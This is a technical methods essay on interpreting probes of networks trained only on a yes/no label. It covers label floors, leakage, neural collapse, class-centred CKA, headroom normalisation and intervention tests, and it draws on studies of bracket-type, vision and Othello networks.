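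The result was similar for a timestamp that correlated with the microscope rim instead of the label. ICON could also detect an artifact that a network did use. When Rane and colleagues trained ten networks on data with the rim in 0 to 90% of the melanoma images, the share of the output that ICON attributed to the rim rose from about 0 to 43%.

On real brain scans, ICON attributed a binge-drinking classifier's output mainly to the person's sex. Retraining the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated lowered its accuracy from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which supports this attribution. In the original network, the label explained almost nothing beyond what sex explained. ICON assigns shared variance to the variable with the largest weight, which may not be the label.

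In a label-only network, that rule can help or hurt. If the label has the largest weight, ICON can assign it variance that belongs to its components. For example, in the layer that holds only the two coins as separate numbers, the sum of the coins correlates more strongly with the AND label (0.82) than with either coin (0.71). ICON would therefore assign a third of the layer's variance to the label, although the layer has no separate variable for it. This makes a low ICON score for a component weaker evidence than a high one. The problem could not show up in the simulated benchmark, because the label there was not a fixed function of the listed concepts.

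### Encoding probes

*Beyond Decodability* proposes encoding probes, which handle shared variance differently. The researcher predicts the activations from all the properties together, refits the regression without one of them, and measures the rise in unexplained variance. This rise is the variance that the omitted property explains and the other properties, in any combination, can't.

In the layer with two separate coins, removing the label from the encoding probe doesn't increase the unexplained variance, since the coins already determine the activations. Removing the left coin increases it by a quarter of the total variance. The left coin actually contributes half, but the right coin and the label together can replace part of that. The encoding probe therefore correctly attributes no variance to the label here, but it leaves half of the variance unassigned. Like ICON, it is observational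 and can't show that the network uses a component.

These two methods are useful for comparing several components or following one through the layers. In an example from *Beyond Decodability*, ordinary probes of a speech network recovered the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies don't show which property shapes the activations more.

### When to prefer regression to splitting

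Under AND, splitting by class is usually the better choice. Only the no class meets the support condition. Regression keeps the yes photographs, but their adjusted component is always 0, so they can only push the probe's weights towards zero.

Regression works better than training a separate probe for each class when the label is continuous or takes many values, or when the researcher also has to remove other variables, such as brightness. It also helps when both classes have too few examples to train a probe on each, provided that the component has roughly the same direction in both. With enough examples, separate probes are safer because they can fit a relationship that reverses between classes, as under XOR. They are also safer when the probes are nonlinear, because the label is constant within each class and a probe can't use it to predict the component.

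## How much component signal survives in trained networks

The layers in the coin examples were invented, so their surviving signal can be calculated exactly. In real networks researchers have to measure it. The evidence is indirect because the studies below trained networks on merged categories, on one visual feature out of several, or on text and images in general. None trained a network on a yes/no function of several components and then decoded one component within each label class. Most compare a probe's score with chance, so readers have to do some recalculation to see how much of the score the label could account for.

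### Four bracket types and a coarse label

Jiang's experiment with four bracket types comes closest to measuring how much component signal survives. Jiang trained some networks on the coarse two-class label and others on the exact type, and wrote down a pass rule before training any of them. The coarse label should be decodable from networks trained on the exact type, but the exact type should not be decodable from networks trained on the coarse label, because the coarse target does not reward separating types within a class. To pass, a probe for the exact type had to score no more than 0.30 at every layer of the coarse-trained networks, where chance was 0.251.

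The first prediction held almost perfectly, with scores of 1.000 in the transformer and 0.999 in Mamba. The second failed, with best-layer scores of 0.591 and 0.506. Jiang therefore called the difference between the two kinds of training "graded rather than categorical".

However, the label floor of 0.50 made the pass mark unattainable. The paper does not specify how the types were grouped, but any division into two classes gives the same floor. If the coarse label can be read from a layer with accuracy q, guessing one type per class is right about q/2 of the time. A score of 0.30 or less would therefore require the coarse label to be readable with at most 60% accuracy, even though the network was trained to output it.

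The result depends heavily on the baseline. The transformer covers 45% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, but only 18% of the distance from the label floor. For Mamba, the figures are 34% and 1%. If each class contains two types, the transformer's score is equivalent to choosing the correct one 59% of the time. That accuracy implies at least about 0.02 bits of information about the type, out of the 1 bit that remains uncertain once the class is known.

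Mamba's margin of 0.006 over the floor may be noise. Jiang gives no spread for these scores, and each is the highest of several layers, which biases it upward. The Mamba result is therefore consistent with the prediction that Jiang rejected, and the transformer result contradicts it only modestly. These margins assume that the coarse label can be decoded perfectly from the best-scoring layer. If it cannot, the floor for that layer is lower and more component signal has survived than the margins indicate.

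A transformer may keep more component signal than Mamba because attention gives it direct access to the open bracket. It could copy the bracket's full identity even though the task requires only the class. Mamba has to store whatever it will need later in a running state of limited size. Jiang did not test this explanation.

### A probing set with a floor of exactly 0.50

Jiang's comparison between networks trained on type and networks trained on depth is easier to interpret because its matched probing set gives a baseline of exactly 0.500. Without matching, bracket counts alone would have predicted the type with an accuracy of 0.755. Jiang matched the examples on bracket counts and on the last four tokens, and probed only at closing brackets that expose an item opened at least eight tokens earlier.

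| Trained to predict | Network | First layer | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Type | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| Exact depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Depth in two classes | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Depth in two classes | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

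The networks trained on depth kept very little information about type. A small neural network probe recovered no more of it than the linear probe, and scored only 0.517 on the last layer of the transformer trained on two depth classes.

The transformer trained on two depth classes is a useful comparison for the coarse-label result, though it is not strictly a test of a label-only network, because type is not a component of depth. It distinguished its two types 57% of the time, and the transformer trained on coarse type distinguished two types in the same class about 59% of the time. Learning the coarse type may therefore have preserved hardly more of the fine distinction than learning a label that ignores type. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of types and different probing sets.

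### Visible features that the label does not need

In an older study, Hermann and Lampinen examined what training does to features that are easy to see but not needed for the task. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to name one of the three features, using seven values of each, and then decoded all three from the upper layers.

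Training made the target feature easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at the ceiling. The other two features became harder to decode but stayed above the chance level of 14.3%. Hermann and Lampinen found the same pattern in images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. They could decode either letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for chance. Training on one letter lowered decoding accuracy for the other.

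Label leakage can't explain these scores, because Hermann and Lampinen fitted and scored their visual decoders on images with uncorrelated features, even when the networks had been trained on correlated ones. In one such experiment, the label was one feature, say shape, and they varied how often a second feature, say colour, took the value paired with that shape. Colour was usually no easier to decode than in an untrained network, and often harder, by an amount that hardly depended on the correlation. It became slightly easier only when the two features matched 90% of the time.

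On images with the training correlation, leakage would have made decodability seem to climb with it, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

So a feature's correlation with the label is not enough to preserve it. The components of an AND are more likely to survive at least partly, because a network can't predict the label perfectly without some information about both. But the network needs only the information that affects the label, and the experiment gives little reason to expect the rest to survive just because the component correlates with the label.

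Hermann and Lampinen's non-visual experiment separates raw inputs from features that a network has to compute. The inputs were 32 bits, and the hard feature was the XOR of two of them. The hard feature could be decoded reliably only from networks that relied on it. When a network relied on the easy feature, even a nonlinear decoder with 2,048 examples recovered little more. But a decoder could read a single input bit about 80% of the time even when the feature it belonged to was useless for the task. It is unclear from the paper whether these decoding examples kept the correlations of the training data. If they did, leakage would have raised the hard feature's score, so the low scores are still informative.

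The same study also compared whole layers using representational similarity analysis, which records how differently a network responds to each pair of inputs, then correlates those records between two networks. The similarity was 0.624 for two networks trained on shape, 0.408 for two trained on texture, and 0.619 for two untrained networks. Networks trained on different features resembled each other less than they resembled an untrained network. In the non-visual experiment, a network trained to report both the easy and the hard feature was very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. Overall similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a layer represents a particular component.

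### Does each class collapse to a point?

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described neural collapse, a process that, if complete, would leave no component signal in the last layer. Training often continues after a network classifies every training example correctly, a stage they call the terminal phase. During this phase, the last-layer activations of examples with the same label draw closer together until the variation within each class is negligible.

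The class averages also move towards a symmetric arrangement, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) explains. For two classes, this arrangement is a pair of points on opposite sides of the overall average. Complete collapse on a yes/no label would therefore reduce the layer to one number, as in the coin example.

In practice, collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* notes that it begins before the terminal phase of training and then proceeds gradually. It may also not extend to new examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the original finding but reports a "failure of test collapse" in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's activations for a probing set of new photographs may therefore contain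 variation that has nearly vanished from its activations for the training photographs. Researchers can check for this by reporting decoding scores separately for new and training photographs.

Variation within a class may still carry information when it is tiny. Suppose a layer holds the number 100Y + 0.01A, where Y is the AND label and A is the left coin. The two classes are about 100 apart, while photographs in the same class differ by at most 0.01. This layer has collapsed by any measure that compares the spread inside the classes with the distance between them. Yet in the no class the number is 0.01 for heads and 0 for tails, so the AUC for the left coin is 1. Decoding depends on whether the remaining differences are large compared with the noise, which is possible at any scale. A probe with a penalty on large weights may miss them unless the researcher first rescales the activations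 by their spread inside the class.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained networks on the five labels until convergence. The activations in each merged class seemed to have collapsed, but an unsupervised clustering method could still reconstruct the original ten classes from them.

This is much better evidence of surviving signal than Jiang's scores. The five labels alone can't separate the two classes in a pair. The clustering method did not use the ten original labels, so it could not have fitted an arbitrary division to them. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the input. The two classes in a pair are different kinds of photograph, and their activations form separate groups even though the network never had to separate them. A component that changes the photograph only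 slightly, or that the network must compute from several parts of the input, may not survive in the same way.

### Coarse labels with many classes

Computer-vision researchers often train networks on coarse labels and test them on finer classes, usually because they want classifiers that need less detailed labelling. *Grafit* (2020) includes two such tests. On CIFAR-100, an image set with a hundred classes, it trains on 20 coarse groups of five classes each and evaluates on the original hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger set with a thousand classes, it trains on 127 coarse labels that Huh and colleagues had defined.

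If the fine classes are equally common, the label floor is the number of coarse classes divided by the number of fine classes. It is 20% for CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, and 12.7% for ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%. A network could therefore encode only the coarse label and still beat chance on the fine classes by a factor of 20 or more.

Training on fewer coarse classes leaks less label information, but it also gives the network less reason to keep detail. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) used only 11 coarse classes for ImageNet, which lowers the floor to about 1%. Training on those 11 classes gave worse results on the thousand fine classes than instance classification, in which a network learns to tell each image from the others without class labels. With instance classification alone, 42.8% of images had a nearest neighbour in the activations from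 the same fine class. Combining the two methods raised this to 51.4%.

Training on the coarse label could produce that rise by reducing matches between images from different coarse groups, such as a bird and a dog, without improving discrimination between fine classes in the same group. Searching for neighbours only among images with the same coarse label would distinguish the two explanations.

### A theory of when classification recovers everything

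Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, give a theoretical reason to expect a lot of surviving signal. They suppose that each image comes from a list z of d hidden numbers, such as position and size, which together form a point on a sphere. Each class c has a central direction v_c, and its images cluster around that direction:

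p(z | c) ∝ exp(κ v_c · z),

where a larger κ makes the cluster tighter. If there are enough classes, spread widely enough, a network that classifies as well as possible has to represent z up to a linear transformation. A linear probe could then read every hidden number, including those that have no obvious connection with the classes.

A yes/no label does not meet the condition on the number of classes. With two classes, the formula gives

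log-odds of yes = κ (v_yes − v_no) · z + constant.

The best possible answer therefore depends on z along only one direction. A network could keep only z's coordinate along that direction, discard everything else about the image, and still classify as well as any other network. In general, C classes require at most C − 1 directions, so the argument can guarantee recovery of all d numbers only if there are at least d + 1 classes.

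In simulations with five hidden numbers, Reizinger and colleagues could linearly predict 97.5% of the variance in those numbers after training on 10 classes and 99.8% after training on 100. With 100 classes but much tighter clusters, the figure fell to 65.5%. They did not report a simulation with two classes.

Their experiments on images suggest that networks often retain more information than their training task requires. The researchers trained networks only to name an object's category, then predicted other factors from the activations. In the Shapes 3D dataset, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.21 when predicted directly from the pixels, 0.89 from the activations of a simple network and 0.99 from those of a convolutional one. For camera elevation in smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, the correlations were 0.15, 0.83 and 0.79.

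These factors do not determine the category, so there is little reason to suspect label leakage. But the comparison with raw pixels does not show that training on the category made the factors readable. Hermann and Lampinen's results show that layers with random weights can also make visible features easy to read, and the published comparison for these datasets does not include an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues tested an untrained network on ImageNet photographs and found that some factors, such as brightness, were already readable.

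### What a yes/no answer reveals about an image

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information about an object reaches a vision-language model's answer. The researchers asked three models questions about images, such as "Is there a grey sphere in the image?", and requested one-word replies. The images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, some with added noise or blur. The researchers then tried to decode the colour, shape, material and size of the object in question from the models' hidden layers and logits.

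A language model computes a logit for every word in its vocabulary, so even when it answers yes or no, it outputs many logits besides the two for those answers. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy across the three models.

| Probe reads | Colour (chance 0.12) | Shape (chance 0.33) | Size (chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.78–0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83–0.89 |
| About 30 to 40 top logits | 0.60–0.84 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.67–0.73 |
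| All variants of yes and no, about 10 to 13 logits | 0.29–0.41 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Top two logits | 0.14 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.55–0.56 |

These probes decode within a single class. Fedzechkina and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer was yes, because an object has to be present to have a colour. The true label was therefore constant and could not leak. The models' responses still varied, because noise often made them answer no, more so for some kinds of object than for others. This may explain the small excess in the top two logits, which is clearest for size. A small object is presumably harder to see through noise, which would lower the logit for yes.

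The table also overstates how much of this information comes from the image. The question always named the object's shape and often its colour, so a probe could succeed by detecting the question's wording. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes mentioned in the question from the unmentioned ones. Probes predicted the mentioned attributes more accurately, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones above chance from the yes and no variants, and with high accuracy from somewhat larger sets of logits.

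The last row matters most for a label-only network, which has no other logits. That row suggests that a graded yes/no output carries little information about the object beyond the answer. But the study does not test the leak described earlier, in which the logit rises with the number of conditions an example meets. The object met all the conditions in every question used for these probes. Testing for that leak would require asking about a grey sphere when the scene contains a grey cube, and checking whether the logit for yes is higher than in a scene with nothing grey and no spheres.

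### Where more signal survives, and where less does

In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNets, features not needed to predict the label became harder to decode with each layer after the last convolutional one. This was also true before training, so training on the label was not the only cause. The last layer of each network trained on shape, texture or colour had only 29 units, which may also have caused information to be lost.

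The vision-language models did not show the same decline. Their best hidden layer was usually an intermediate one, but the last was typically about as good, and most of the loss came between the last hidden layer and the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that transformers add each layer's output to its input, which tends to preserve information. The absence of a component signal in the output therefore does not imply that the last hidden layer has lost it too.

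Neural collapse implies that the variation within each class shrinks with longer training, but the experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that information can remain after most of that variation is gone. Decodability can also rise and then fall during training. In one version of Hermann and Lampinen's non-visual experiment, the easy feature could be decoded about 75% of the time before training. It became more decodable early in training, then less decodable as the networks learned the hard feature.

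Comparisons between networks at different stages of training can therefore mislead. In Jiang's first comparison, at 1.4 billion parameters, the accuracy of decoding the bracket type was near chance for one run of Pythia, a transformer, and 0.808 for one run of Mamba. The apparent difference between the two designs disappeared when Jiang compared them at equal accuracy on the task they were learning.

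**Pretraining** probably matters more than either. Jiang's small networks started from random weights, and those trained on depth kept almost no information about type. The two networks with 1.4 billion parameters had been pretrained on large amounts of text. Before they were trained on brackets, a probe could read the type from them with accuracies of 0.859 and 0.844. Accuracy was between 0.844 and 0.871 at the four checkpoints Jiang compared during and after bracket training, so most of the signal was evidently present before that training began.

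However, part of this signal may come from simple cues such as bracket counts. Jiang does not say whether the probing set for the large networks was matched on these counts. If it was not, and counts are as informative there as they were for the small networks, counts alone would give about 0.75, and the signal beyond them would be closer to 0.1 than to 0.35.

Much of the information about tense in Ravichander and colleagues' sentence classifiers likewise came from pretrained word embeddings. The vision-language models had learned to describe images in general before they received any yes/no questions.

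**Components visible in the input** also tend to keep more signal. Colour, object size and single input bits often remained readable in networks whose tasks did not require them, while an XOR of two bits and the type of a distant open bracket were hard to recover from small networks whose tasks did not require them. The coins in the photographs are also visible features. If a researcher fine-tunes a pretrained image network on "A and B", a probe may well distinguish heads from tails on the left among photographs labelled "no" even before fine-tuning. Running the same within-class probe before fine-tuning would show how much of the final score was already there.

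## What a comparison with a component-trained network can establish

Researchers who train a second network on the components usually want to support an argument like this one:

1. The component-trained network encodes the components.
2. The label-only network scores nearly as high under the same probe, or its activations closely resemble those of the component-trained network.
3. Therefore, the label-only network has learned the components.

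The first premise is fairly safe for the last hidden layer. If a network identifies both coins correctly, a linear probe can read both from that layer, because the network computes its answers as weighted sums of the layer's activations. The premise is less certain for earlier layers. In Jiang's transformer trained on bracket type, a probe for type on the first layer scored barely above guessing.

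The second premise can be true without supporting the conclusion, because both networks encode the label. A layer that encodes both coins also determines whether both show heads, which is the label. The two networks therefore have the label in common even if the label-only network encodes nothing else about the coins.

### Similarity measures and the shared label

Comparing whole layers does not avoid the problem. Besides representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed for comparing networks. The researcher first subtracts each activation's overall average. For every pair of photographs i and j, the researcher then multiplies their activations together and adds up the products, which gives a table K for one network and a table L for the other. Linear CKA is the cosine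 similarity between these tables, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) explains:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose one layer holds only the AND label and another holds the two coins as separate numbers. Their CKA is 0.47, although the first layer can't tell apart any two photographs with the same label. (Under XOR it would be 0, because the label is uncorrelated with either coin.)

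The inflation is worse when the label accounts for much of the variance in both layers. Suppose one layer encodes the label and the left coin, and the other encodes the label and the right coin, with the label coded as 0 or 2 and each coin as 0 or 1. Their CKA is 0.92, although they encode different coins. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) describes the limiting case, in which a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer and CKA reduces to the squared cosine similarity between the layers' values along those directions. In a label-only network close to neural collapse, that direction encodes the label.

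The remedy is to subtract each class's mean from both networks' activations and recompute the similarity. The layer that encodes only the label then has no variation left to compare. For the two layers with different coins, CKA falls from 0.92 to 0.25. The remaining 0.25 is the square of the coins' correlation, −0.5, among the photographs labeled no. CKA also ignores scale, so the class-centred value may describe only a tiny part of the original variation. Researchers should therefore also report the share of each layer's variance that lies within classes.

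The nearest precedent removes a different shared influence, the similarity of the inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, noted that two networks can look alike because similar inputs produce similar activations in both. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained image classifier. In the first layer, the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on other images. After they regressed input similarity out of each network's table, the CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order.

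Their correction helped most in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, it distinguished every pair of related networks from random pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. From the fifth block on, neither method distinguished more than 4% of the related pairs. Class-centring should matter more in late layers, where a network trained on a label has had more layers in which to separate the classes.

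Low similarity is also poor evidence that a component is missing. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report both an easy feature and a hard one. The network got both right on new data, but the easy feature explained over half the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy ones. This is partly because a network can compute a function such as XOR in several ways that discard different information, so two networks can solve the same task with different activations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that CKA falls when a group of activations shifts, even if a linear classifier can still separate the groups perfectly.

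Small classes make the estimates less reliable. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator and studies a related distance that has one. Researchers using CKA can at least measure its chance level by randomly re-pairing the two networks' activations among photographs with the same label.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Probe scores need a scale that starts at the label floor instead of at guessing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a general version of one. Let T be the quantity to predict, O some restricted information that the researcher chooses in advance, and I the network's full input, which includes O. The two reference points are

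floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T),

where E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance of T that remains for someone who knows O. Each is the R² of the best possible prediction from that information. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and a layer whose probe scores R² has the normalised score

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than O, and a score of 1 means it does as well as possible. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

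This is closely related to conditional probing. Dividing the gain from conditional probing by the headroom gives a second normalised score. In theory, this score is never lower than U, and the difference between the two is the part of O's information about T that the layer has lost.

Garg uses transformers that combine the results of simulated scientific studies to show why the division matters. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much their true effects vary. On new data with noisier studies, the gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the data contained less information to find. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the normalised score stayed at 0.95. Without the division, the drop in gain would suggest that the representation had deteriorated.

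Headroom can vanish because of weak target sensitivity or weak identification. Target sensitivity is weak when T hardly depends on the hidden variable that the network has to infer, which raises the floor towards the ceiling. Identification is weak when the input contains too little information about that variable, which lowers the ceiling. Both problems have close counterparts in component probing. If the right coin lands heads 90% of the time, the AND label explains 82% of the variance in the left coin, which leaves a headroom of 0.18 even if the photographs are perfectly clear. The ceiling falls if glare hides the left coin in most of the photographs.

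#### Othello and number comparisons

Garg applied the scheme to Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had decoded the state of the board from its activations. A move in Othello can flip the opponent's discs, so a disc's current colour may not be that of the player who placed it. Garg's floor used who had placed each disc and when, but ignored flips. It predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 0.80 accuracy.

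A linear probe on the network scored 0.74, far above the 0.46 from guessing but below the floor, giving a U of −0.30. When the categories were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, the linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92% of the headroom. The network therefore tracks flips, in a form that the black-and-white probe missed.

These figures depend on the choice of floor and the kind of decoder. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.89, which is 72% of the headroom above a floor that uses only the square's position and the move number, but 45% of the headroom above the floor that includes who placed the disc. The −0.30 compares a linear probe with a floor from a nonlinear decoder. When both use a linear decoder, the figure is −0.07. The conclusion is the same, but a fair comparison should use the same kind of decoder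 for the probe and the floor.

Garg also examined published probes for whether a statement is true. Two of the datasets compare the sizes of numbers. A classifier that received only fragments of the wording, with no language model, scored 0.99 and 0.97 on them, so a high probe score there is almost no evidence about the model. But probes trained on these two datasets and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations scored 0.97, while the wording classifier fell to 0.49. Testing on examples where the wording no longer predicted the label gave the probes room to outperform the classifier. Choosing a probing set in which the label and the component are unrelated is the same remedy, but this is impossible for AND.

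U is very unstable when the headroom is small. For probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from a conversation, the floors were 0.92 to 0.98, so differences of a few points produced values of U from −1.17 to 0.27. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases.

### Using the label as the floor

For a label-only network, T is the component and O is the label, so the researcher can calculate the floor from the counts. The ceiling is harder to calculate because, although the coins are visible and the full input therefore allows a perfect score, a linear probe on a particular layer might not reach that score in any network. The same probe's score on a component-trained network of the same design serves as a practical ceiling.

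The ceiling set by the component-trained network is not a true upper bound. If that network learned its task poorly, the ceiling is too low and U is too high, possibly above 1. The researcher should check that the network identifies the components accurately before using it for comparison.

Suppose a probe for the left coin has these accuracies under the AND label with fair coins:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
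|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Label alone | 0.75 |
| Label-only network | 0.87 |
| Component-trained network | 0.99 |

The label-only network's accuracy of 0.87 is (0.87 − 0.50) / (0.99 − 0.50) = 76% of the way from guessing to the component-trained network's 0.99, but (0.87 − 0.75) / (0.99 − 0.75) = 50% of the way if the starting point is the label floor of 0.75. A network that holds only the label would score 51% on the first scale and 0% on the second.

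The 50% also holds among the photographs labeled no, provided that every probe classifies the yes photographs correctly. Accuracy has an advantage over AUC here because, with fair coins, neither the right coin alone nor an exact count of heads would raise accuracy above the floor, although an output that weights the coins unequally still could.

### Was the signal there before training?

Even a valid score above the floor doesn't show that training produced it. To determine that, the researcher needs the same probe's score on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw pixels. If the label-only network started from a pretrained one, the pretrained network is the more relevant reference.

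Leakage can distort this comparison too. Suppose a probe for the left coin scores 0.70 on the untrained network and 0.75 on the label-only network. The second score is exactly the label floor, so training may have erased everything about the coin except what the label implies, even though the coin seems easier to read after training. The untrained network has not learned to compute the label, so its probe lacks this advantage. Comparing the two networks within the no class, or giving the label to both probes, corrects the distortion.

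In the worked example, suppose a probe given the label and an untrained network's activations scores 0.84, and adding the label-only network's activations raises this to 0.88. If the ceiling is still 0.99, training accounts for (0.88 − 0.84) / (0.99 − 0.84) = 27% of the remaining headroom. The label-only network still recovers half of the headroom above the label, but the probe could get much of that half from random weights.

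A network can still use information that was already decodable before training. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two features predicted the label equally well, networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Training may do little to improve a feature that the random layers already supply in usable form. The untrained network's score therefore helps show whether the trained network learned to represent the coin, but not whether it uses that information.

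Comparing the networks' similarity also requires an untrained network as a reference, for the same reason. If the component-trained network resembles an untrained network as much as it resembles the label-only one, the resemblance is not evidence that training on the label produced the components.

### A null result in a late layer

If the component-trained network encodes the left coin within the no class and the label-only network does not, this difference does not show that the label-only network used a shortcut. A network can compute what the left coin shows, use the result, and then discard it.

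Consider a small network that computes AND in two layers. Its first layer has two activations, a and b, which are 1 when the left and right coins show heads and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one:

h = max(0, a + b − 1).

The value of h is 1 for two heads and 0 otherwise, so the network answers yes when h is above one half. For comparison, a second network holds only the number of heads, n, in its first layer and computes max(0, n − 1) in its second. The table gives the AUC for the left coin among photographs labeled no.

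| Layer | Network that checks each coin | Network that counts heads |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second layers are identical for every photograph, so no probe there could distinguish the two networks. The first layers differ because only the network that checks each coin records which coin landed heads.

A component-trained network would score 1.00 in both layers, because it has to keep the values of both coins until the end to report them. A gap between the two kinds of network in a late layer may therefore reflect only what each has to output. Researchers should compare them at every layer and not treat the last hidden layer as a summary of the computation.

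Failing to find the left coin in every layer is stronger evidence, especially if the same probe, with the same number of examples, finds it in the component-trained network. That network serves as a positive control because it shows that the probe can detect the coin in at least one network. The label-only network could still encode the coin differently, such as in a weak signal or one that only a nonlinear probe can read. Lampinen and colleagues point to an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple probe could fail at every step of such a calculation even though the result depends on the hidden values.

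### What an intervention could add

To find out whether the network uses the left coin, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. As a working standard, Lampinen and colleagues call something a representation only if researchers can decode it reliably and changing it alters the system's behaviour in the expected way.

For AND, switching the encoded left coin from tails to heads should change the answer from no to yes when the right coin shows heads, and leave it at no when the right coin shows tails. If the direction carries the label instead, the switch would push the answer towards yes in both cases. This is a better test than deleting a direction and checking whether accuracy falls, because deleting label information also lowers accuracy.

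The direction should come from a probe that could not have used the label. The researcher can, for example, fit the probe only on photographs with tails on the right, which are all labeled "no", and then apply the direction to photographs with heads on the right, where the left coin decides the answer.

In the network that checks each coin, this intervention changes a from 0 to 1, and the answer then depends only on the right coin, as it should. The network that counts heads also passes this test, because adding one to the count turns one head into two. The researcher can tell the two networks apart by decoding the right coin after the intervention. The decoded value stays the same if the network stores the coins separately, but shifts if both coins are decoded from a single count.

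A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that the network uses the decoded information, though not always that it has a separate variable for each component. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may hold another representation of the coin, or the edit may have produced activations that no photograph would. Running the same edit on the component-trained network checks the method, since it should change the reported left coin and leave the reported right coin unchanged.

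### The numbers to report

Garg recommends stating the target, the floor information and the ceiling information before looking at any probe scores. For a label-only network, a sound comparison then reports the following for each layer, on held-out examples and across several training runs:

- the number of examples with each combination of label and component values, and the majority rate and label floor that follow from them
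- how accurately a probe reads the label from each network
- the component's overall and within-class scores in the label-only, component-trained and untrained networks and in the raw input, plus the pretrained network if there was one
- the scores that remain after shuffling the component within each class
- the gain over a baseline that contains the logit, and over one that contains the label and the other components, wherever the component still varies
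- the share of headroom recovered, next to the floor, the ceiling and the raw score
- class-centred similarity to the component-trained network, if the argument relies on similarity, with the same figure for an untrained network and for a second component-trained run
- the effect of changing the encoded component on the network's answer, listed separately for each combination of the other components.
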